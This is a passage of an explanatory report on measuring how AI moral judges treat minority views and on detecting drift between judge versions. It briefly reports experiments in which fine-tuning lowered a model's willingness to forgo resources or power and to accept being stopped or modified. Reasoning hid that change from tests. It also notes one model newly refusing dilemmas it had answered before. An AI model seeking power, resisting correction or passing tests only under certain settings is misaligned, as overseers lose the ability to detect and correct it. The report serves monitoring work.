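Changing the welfare function's power from 1 to −5 raised the accuracy of the data for the worst-served 10% by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. The function favored people with low scores only mildly because the researchers first added 0.5 to every score. A person at 77% (typical of the worst-served tenth before any questions) counted only about 1.3 times as much as one at 82%. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people raised that group's scores by much more, 9 to 10 points, and lowered everyone else's somewhat. But these choices mattered much less after the researchers trained models on the data. Results for the same people then differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the power and weights.

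### Models that know the user

Two other methods from 2026 do better for minorities by treating users differently.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure each group's distortion, which is the best welfare a fixed mix of answers could give the group divided by the welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the model matches the best fixed mix. Because the comparison is with what is achievable for that group, a group doesn't look neglected just because its members disagree. Their algorithm learns a mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. Its guarantee covers every listed group at once, including overlapping ones. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but covering a group that makes up 1% of users requires ten times as many users in total as covering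 one that makes up 10%.

They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The worst-off of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one mix for everyone and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random. Learning one mix for everyone raised average welfare but left the worst-off group further from its best mix than random choice did.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to predict an individual user's preferences. It first trains one model on all users, which mostly learns majority preferences, and then trains copies further on minority groups to make specialists. A final model learns to match the appropriate specialist on each training example. In use, the final model needs no group label, but it does need the user's identity and past choices. The table shows accuracy on two datasets, each with 15% minority users.

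| | Personal-LLM: minority / majority | DSP: minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7% / 87.9% | 31.5% / 78.8% |
| Model given user information | 70.3% / 89.3% | 69.7% / 78.4% |
| The same, with minority examples weighted up | 73.3% / 90.1% | 72.7% / 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% / 74.5% | 82.7% / 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% / 91.1% | 74.5% / 78.7% |

PAFO greatly improved accuracy for minority users, with almost no loss for the majority. Most of the gain over the standard model came from knowing the user, and PAFO's own method added about five points. On DSP, the standard model was right about minority users only 31.5% of the time, much worse than guessing. This suggests that minority users often wanted the opposite of what the majority wanted, in which case a model can be right about both groups only if it can tell them apart.

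A moral judge could use the same information to give each group its own verdict. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equal groups that want opposite answers. Any fixed mix of the two answers satisfies half the people on average, while a model that recognises the groups satisfies everyone. This is attractive for matters of taste, such as coffee, but a moral judge that worked this way would tell people what they already believe and would no longer have one position on the case.

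### When groups hold opposite views

Whether worst-group training can help everyone depends on why a group's score is low. If the groups agree on the right verdict but the judge gets it wrong for one of them, perhaps because it misreads that group's dialect, better training can raise every group's score. If two groups hold opposite views of the same case, a judge that gives everyone the same verdict must disagree with at least one of them.

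Suppose everyone in one group says "acceptable" and everyone in the other says "wrong". A judge that says "acceptable" with probability *q* agrees with the first group at rate *q* and with the second at rate 1 − *q*. The lower rate is highest at *q* = 0.5, so the max-min solution is a coin flip, regardless of the groups' sizes.

The groups don't have to be unanimous. If a share *a* of a group says "acceptable", the judge's agreement with it is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*q*. This rises with *q* if *a* is above one half and falls if *a* is below it, but it always equals one half at *q* = 0.5. When two groups have opposite majorities, any move away from a coin flip therefore takes one of them below 50%. On abortion, which 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans in the Gallup poll call acceptable, the worst-group score is 18% for a judge that always says "acceptable" and 50% for one that flips a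 coin. (If the score is instead the absolute difference from each party's answers, the best judge says "acceptable" 45.5% of the time, midway between the parties. Their sizes are again irrelevant.)

Each cell below gives a judge's average agreement with all people, followed by its worst-group score, for two unanimous groups.

| Judge | Groups 50/50 | Groups 80/20 | Groups 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
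| Always gives one verdict (the larger group's, if sizes differ) | 50% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Answers in proportion to group size | 50% / 50% | 68% / 20% | 98% / 1% |
| Flips a coin | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

The welfare functions described earlier connect these three judges. If each person's score is the judge's rate of agreement with them, the best solution for any power below 1 is

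odds of the larger group's verdict = (larger share / smaller share)^(1 / (1 − power))

As the power approaches 1, the judge always gives the larger group's verdict. At 0, where the function becomes an average of logarithms, the judge gives each group's verdict in proportion to the group's size. As the power becomes very negative, the judge's choice approaches a coin flip. At −5, a 99% majority would get its verdict only 68% of the time.

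To interpret a low worst-group score, evaluators can compare the groups' majority labels case by case, if each group has enough raters. Where the labels agree, a low score points to a problem the developer can fix. Where they differ, the score mainly reflects how often the judge sides with each group, and training the judge to raise it makes its verdicts more random. For those cases, publishing every group's score is more informative than publishing only the lowest.

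### How much weight a small group should have

Chakraborty and colleagues justify max-min training by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should do as well as possible for whoever is worst off. The case for this rule is strongest when the same people lose every time. If two groups always disagree on a set of cases, a judge that follows the majority never agrees with the smaller group. Sorensen and colleagues similarly warn that majoritarian welfare functions are open to a tyranny of the majority.

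However, raising the worst-group score can greatly reduce overall agreement. If two groups make up 99% and 1% of the population, replacing the majority's verdict with a coin flip means that, out of every 100 people, an average of 49.5 fewer in the majority and 0.5 more in the minority get the verdict they agree with. The rule is also about individuals, but developers apply it to groups, so it doesn't protect someone who disagrees with their own group.

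The max-min judge's verdict can depend on how the researcher defines the groups. At most 17% of Americans in the Gallup poll consider birth control wrong. If the researcher divides people by age, a majority in every group may find it acceptable, and the judge will then rate it acceptable. But if the researcher groups people by their answers, so that the objectors form their own group, the judge picks either answer with equal probability.

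Some views may not deserve protection. A minority might accept an act because its members have the facts wrong or don't care about the people the act harms. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population's answers has the same problem, because a model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. They suggest limiting answers to reasonable ones. An answer would qualify if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supported it or if significant parts of the population agreed with it, subject to further restrictions such as safety.

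Such a window would exclude some cruel or mistaken views, but someone has to decide where it ends. If views are included based on their popularity, the smallest minorities lose their protection again, including any that are right, as opponents of slavery were when they were a small minority in many places. If experts or the developer decide, the judge represents the population only within limits the population did not set.

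One reply to these worries is that a judge can record a view without adopting it. For example, it can report that 83% of people find birth control acceptable and that some consider it wrong. No answer to "Is this acceptable?" satisfies opposed groups, but the share of each group that finds something acceptable is a matter of fact, so a judge can be accurate about every group at once. Worst-group scores and worst-group training then work as they do on other factual questions, and giving a small group weight in the score doesn't require the judge to be less accurate about the majority. Even a repugnant view can be worth recording accurately, since people may want to know how common it is.

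Sorensen and colleagues note that reporting a range of views can create false balance if the range is poorly chosen, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has.

The reply fails when the judge must give a single verdict. A content moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and a hospital with one kidney has to choose a patient. A developer who knows that people split 60/40 still needs a rule for choosing, such as following the majority, holding a lottery, giving some groups extra weight, or handing the case to a person. Putting off the decision doesn't avoid the choice, because the post stays up in the meantime.

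## Detecting change between versions of a judge

Developers may retrain a judge, compress it to save money, reword its instructions or move it to a newer underlying model. To find out whether such a change caused drift, they must compare the old and new versions and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Choose a fixed set of cases, with far more contested and rare ones than people ask about in practice, and sort them into strata. Keeping the set fixed rules out a change in the mix of cases as an explanation.
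2. Test the old version on the whole set twice and count the verdicts that differ. This measures the noise.
3. Test the new version with the same wording, settings and number of runs.
4. Compare the two versions case by case. In each stratum, count the verdicts lost (only the old version matched the majority label) and gained (only the new version matches it). Also compare how often each version gives the minority's answer.
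5. Raise an alarm for any stratum that changes by more than a threshold chosen in advance, whether its score falls or rises.
6. To report an average, weight each stratum by its share of real use.

The invented results below come from 900 cases. Each version answered every case 11 times per test, because an odd number of runs rules out ties.

| Stratum | Cases | Lost / gained, old version tested twice | Lost / gained, old to new | Change in accuracy | Answers against the majority: people / old / new |
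|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, settled | 300 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 17 | +4.7 points | 7% / 10% / 6% |
| Everyday, contested | 300 | 11 / 9 | 50 / 16 | −11.3 points | 35% / 36% / 44% |
| Medicine and death, contested | 150 | 6 / 5 | 12 / 32 | +13.3 points | 38% / 36% / 22% |
| Rare, settled | 150 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 0 | 4% / 8% / 8% |
| All | 900 | 20 / 18 | 68 / 68 | 0 | – |

Accuracy over all 900 cases is the same for both versions, but 136 verdicts changed between them, compared with 38 between two runs of the old version. The new version is clearly worse on everyday contested cases. On medicine and death, its accuracy rose by 13 points, but the last column shows that it gives the minority's answer much less often than the old version, which gave it about as often as people do. A check that flags only falling accuracy would miss this change.

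Suppose 80% of real questions are everyday and settled, 15% everyday and contested, 4% about medicine and death, and 1% rare. The weighted change is 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.15 × 11.3 + 0.04 × 13.3 = +2.6 points, so a developer who published only the average would report an improvement.

Adding extra contested and rare cases makes the average slightly less precise. If the old version's accuracy in the four strata was 92%, 70%, 68% and 94%, its weighted average has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.1 for 900 cases drawn at random from real use. But the random sample would contain only about 36 cases on medicine and death, and nine rare ones. A judge that got all nine rare cases right could still fail on up to 28% of such cases (the 95% upper limit). With 150 rare cases and no errors, that limit is 2%.

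### Noise from run to run

Even an unchanged judge will reverse some of its verdicts from one test to the next. The table shows how often two tests of the same version give different verdicts on a case.

| How often the judge gives its more common answer | One run per test | 11 runs per test |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 14% |
| 60% | 48% | 37% |
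| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A judge that matches a 60/40 split among people will therefore change its verdict on that case in 37% of repeat tests, while a judge that always gives the majority's answer will never change it. A developer who treated every changed verdict as a fault would favour one-sided judges. On contested cases, it is better to compare how often the two versions give each answer. The noise correction for squared gaps, from the section on consensus levels, also works here if the old version's runs replace the raters' answers.

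Models differ in how much their answers vary when a question is repeated. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put identical questions about moral dilemmas to three models days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. If 10% of verdicts changed after an update, that would exceed the usual variation of the two Claude models but not Luna's. Yet Luna's average position across the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

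In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls comparing a version with itself a null test. He asked each of 40 combinations of model and settings the same questions twice. On one group of questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance alone.

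Kaplan also found that the same model's scores varied by up to about three points between server instances. Running the old and new versions side by side is therefore safer than comparing new answers with stored ones.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a change that is really there. If the two versions answer separate random samples of cases, 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about

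cases per version = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power. For a fall from 70% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 cases per version.

If both versions answer the same cases, the number needed is

cases = 7.85 × [*w* + *i* − (*w* − *i*)²] / (*w* − *i*)²

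where *w* is the share of cases that get worse and *i* the share that improve. If 15% get worse and 5% improve, accuracy again falls by 10 points, but the test takes only 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 150 cases. Pairing helps because the two versions agree on most cases, and those cases add no noise to the difference. If their verdicts were unrelated, 28% of cases would get worse and 18% would improve, and the paired test would also need about 350.

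Testing a stratum directly can reduce the number of cases needed even further. In the earlier example of 900 settled and 100 contested cases, a test with separate samples would need about 3,050 cases per version to detect the two-point fall in the pooled score, but about 90 to detect the 20-point fall on contested cases alone.

Extra runs and rewordings don't replace extra cases. Kaplan used a language model to phrase most questions in six ways, and answers to different phrasings of one question tended to be correlated. Treating them as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three, so he counted each question once. With 30 questions per topic, he could detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and topic. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better scoring model would have helped little,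 because the scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

When the test detects no change, the report should give the largest change the test could have missed, which is more informative than "no change". Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In the invented table, the rare stratum lost three verdicts and gained three out of 150, which gives a range of about ±2.7 points.

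### False alarms

Testing 20 strata independently at the 5% level gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the test in each of the 20 strata uses a 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. It also raises the number of cases the paired comparison needs from 150 to about 280 per stratum. With only 150, the comparison's power falls from 80% to about 41%.

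**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real changes. The developer ranks the strata by p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be below 5%/20, the next below 5%/19, and so on. The developer stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

The **Benjamini–Hochberg method** instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 1/20 of 5%, the second smallest with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. The developer finds the largest p-value below its threshold and raises an alarm for that stratum and every stratum with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related.

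Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Without a correction, all four count as alarms. Bonferroni and Holm keep only the first, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three. A developer deciding whether to block a release might prefer the stricter methods, while one choosing which cases to read by hand can tolerate some false alarms.

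A developer who can get more cases can instead test every stratum at the 5% level, then retest only the flagged strata on new cases. If nothing has changed, testing 20 strata produces one false alarm on average, and each false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it 64% of the time. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of the change because a flagged result, like the lowest of many group scores, is partly due to chance.

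False alarms also build up over time. If a developer releases a version every month and keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% per release, the chance of at least one in a year is about 45%.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose accuracy in a stratum of 150 cases falls by two points at each release, and 20% of verdicts change each time. Each comparison would detect the drop only about 9% of the time, although accuracy would be 20 points lower after ten releases. Evaluators should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older version.

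### Evidence that drift is selective

Huang came across drift while measuring how the form of a question affects models' answers to moral dilemmas. He tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again about seven weeks later, under the same model name and with reasoning switched off. The printed order of the options affected its answers less the second time, with the size of the effect falling from 0.176 to 0.091, where 1 is the largest possible effect. The effect of asking if the model opposed an action, instead of if it approved, stayed at 0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had answered before.

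The first figure is imprecise because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also showed falls of 41% and 48%. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model's weights are fixed, but the software around it, such as safety classifiers, may change. Huang could not identify which part had changed.

These measures describe answering habits rather than moral views, but a change in those habits can look like drift in a monitoring report. Suppose a judge calls an act acceptable in 70% of runs when "acceptable" is the first option and in 50% when it is the second. If the effect of order halves in the next version, the figures become 65% and 55%. The average across both orders is still 60%, but a developer who always listed "acceptable" first would record a five-point fall. Huang found that effects of this kind were largest on dilemmas where a model was close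 to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. False drift is therefore most likely on cases where the judge is close to undecided.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking about each case in both orders and with several wordings. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them. A developer who uses this method should have the same classifier score both versions of the judge, so that a change in the classifier isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.

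Kaplan deliberately caused drift by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 subtly harmful answers to medical questions. He then tested it on seven kinds of behaviour unrelated to medicine. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power for itself, and by about 16 points on questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified.

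This first run had only 47 questions. If the seven behaviours counted equally, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the overall score by about five points, which is within the interval. The overall score may therefore have missed the change both because the average diluted it and because the test was small. Kaplan then wrote new questions on the two affected behaviours. On these, the first fall shrank to 12 points (8 to 17) and the second to about three, a fall he does not regard as reliable.

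In his main experiments, he found that reasoning can hide a change. He trained another copy on a mixture of advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores on the questions about seeking resources or power differed by only 1.2 points. When they answered without reasoning, the gap was 30.4 points. In a further experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) were enough to shrink the gap from 21 points to 5.

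One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed the model's direct answers. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Whatever the cause, a judge could pass a test with reasoning on, then give different verdicts after an operator shortens or disables its reasoning to save money. Developers therefore need to test every reasoning setting that people will use.

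Neither study measured minority views directly. Kaplan chose questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, the opposite of contested cases. Huang studied the form of the question and did not treat people's answers as a target. Together, the studies show that parts of a model's behaviour can change separately and that test settings can hide a change.

### Compression and unusual cases

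Older research on model compression found selective loss more directly. Developers compress a model by removing some of its parameters (pruning) or storing its parameters less precisely (quantisation). They usually check that average accuracy has barely changed.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues compared groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers, looking for images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Average accuracy changed little, but the damage was concentrated on a small share of images, which were often atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a 2020 study of face photographs, they found that compression reduced performance more on groups that were rare in the training data.

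In 2024, Dutta and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. Compressed models had nearly the same accuracy as the originals, but many of their answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The compression studies are only suggestive evidence about moral judges, because even an atypical photograph has a correct label, whereas a minority-held judgment may not be a mistake. Still, a compressed judge is a new version, so there is good reason to test it on rare and contested cases before it replaces the original.

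### Moral values across releases

Studies of successive releases mostly measure broad values, not individual verdicts. Kaplan reports that Naser (2026) traced how moral values changed across released versions of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values expressed by successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models cluster more and more tightly, and that training models to follow instructions also tightened the clusters and moved their centres. This narrowing is consistent with a loss of minority answers, but it does not show which views disappeared or on which cases.

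*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found mostly stable moral profiles in models on six platforms, with a few exceptions. But a profile summarizes many answers, so individual verdicts can change in opposite directions without altering it.

Upgrading a judge to a more capable model may move its moral judgments further from people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' responses to 116 short moral scenarios with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Each provider's larger and more capable models were further from the human responses. The paper compared different models rather than tracking one judge over time, but a developer who upgrades a judge also switches from a less capable model to a more capable one.

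Results for one release are a poor guide to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the trustworthiness of four families of open models over three generations each. They object that developers often carry a score over from one version to the next as if the model had not changed. Across 36,000 individual decisions, the average change between neighbouring generations was well above what they would expect from chance.

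Developers can also misidentify the cause of a change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to grade another model's answers and found a strong effect in May and none in June. Liu attributes the difference to an unannounced update. But the effect returned in late June when Liu accessed the same named version through another provider, so the first provider's service could also have been responsible. A developer who keeps a copy of the old version can rerun it to see whether its answers have changed too.

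### When people change their minds

A judge's verdicts may also change because people's views have changed, so some of the cases need new human ratings. On any group of cases,

drift = (new judge − old judge) − (people now − people before)

where each term is the share of "acceptable" answers. If the judge's share rises from 50% to 62% and people's rises from 52% to 56%, the drift is 12 − 4 = 8 points.

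Comparing shares of opinion is better than comparing majority labels. If opinion on a case moves from 52/48 to 48/52, the majority label reverses, and a judge that keeps giving the same answer goes from always right to always wrong on that case, although only 4% of people have changed sides.

Measuring a change of opinion on a single case takes many raters. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 people each time if the two samples are separate. Averaging over a stratum takes fewer raters per case, provided the answers come from many different people. Suppose researchers collect 40 answers on each of 50 contested cases, and repeat this a year later. If every answer comes from a different person, the average change has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If 40 people answer all 50 cases the first year and another 40 do so the next, the standard error could be as high as 11 points,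 because a person's views on related cases tend to be correlated. Researchers also have to recruit people in the same way both times, or a different mix of raters will look like a change of opinion.

Researchers should re-rate some cases from the strata with alarms and others chosen at random from the whole set. If they re-rated only the cases on which the judge had changed, they would miss those on which people's views had changed but the judge's answers had not. The judge would not have drifted on those cases, but its answers would be out of date.

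### When developers tune to the test

A set of cases stops being a fair test once developers use it to improve the judge, even if they never train on it. Suppose they try 20 candidate versions, each truly 70% accurate on a stratum, and keep the one that scores highest on the stratum's 150 cases. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will score about 77% on average by luck alone. Real candidates are more alike, so the effect is usually smaller. Still, an inflated score can hide a real fall in accuracy, and the next version may set off a false alarm just by returning to 70%.

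In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in search engine research, where language models now do much of the grading. They recommend regularly collecting new human judgments on new topics, since a lower score on those topics suggests that a system has memorised or overfitted the old ones. They also want a trusted organisation to keep some of the test hidden. They advise checking the grading models against human judgments repeatedly, because those models change too.

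For a moral judge, developers could tune on one half of the cases while someone else keeps the other half hidden and reports only which strata have alarms. Halving the number of cases makes the smallest detectable change about 1.4 times as large, so the hidden half needs its own supply of contested and rare cases. Developers still learn a little about the hidden cases from each alarm, and if they revise a judge until the alarms stop, they are tuning to that half too.

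Whoever keeps the hidden cases can replace some of them each year, perhaps a fifth. The old version has to answer the new cases before the developer retires it, because otherwise there will be no earlier answers to compare with the next version's.
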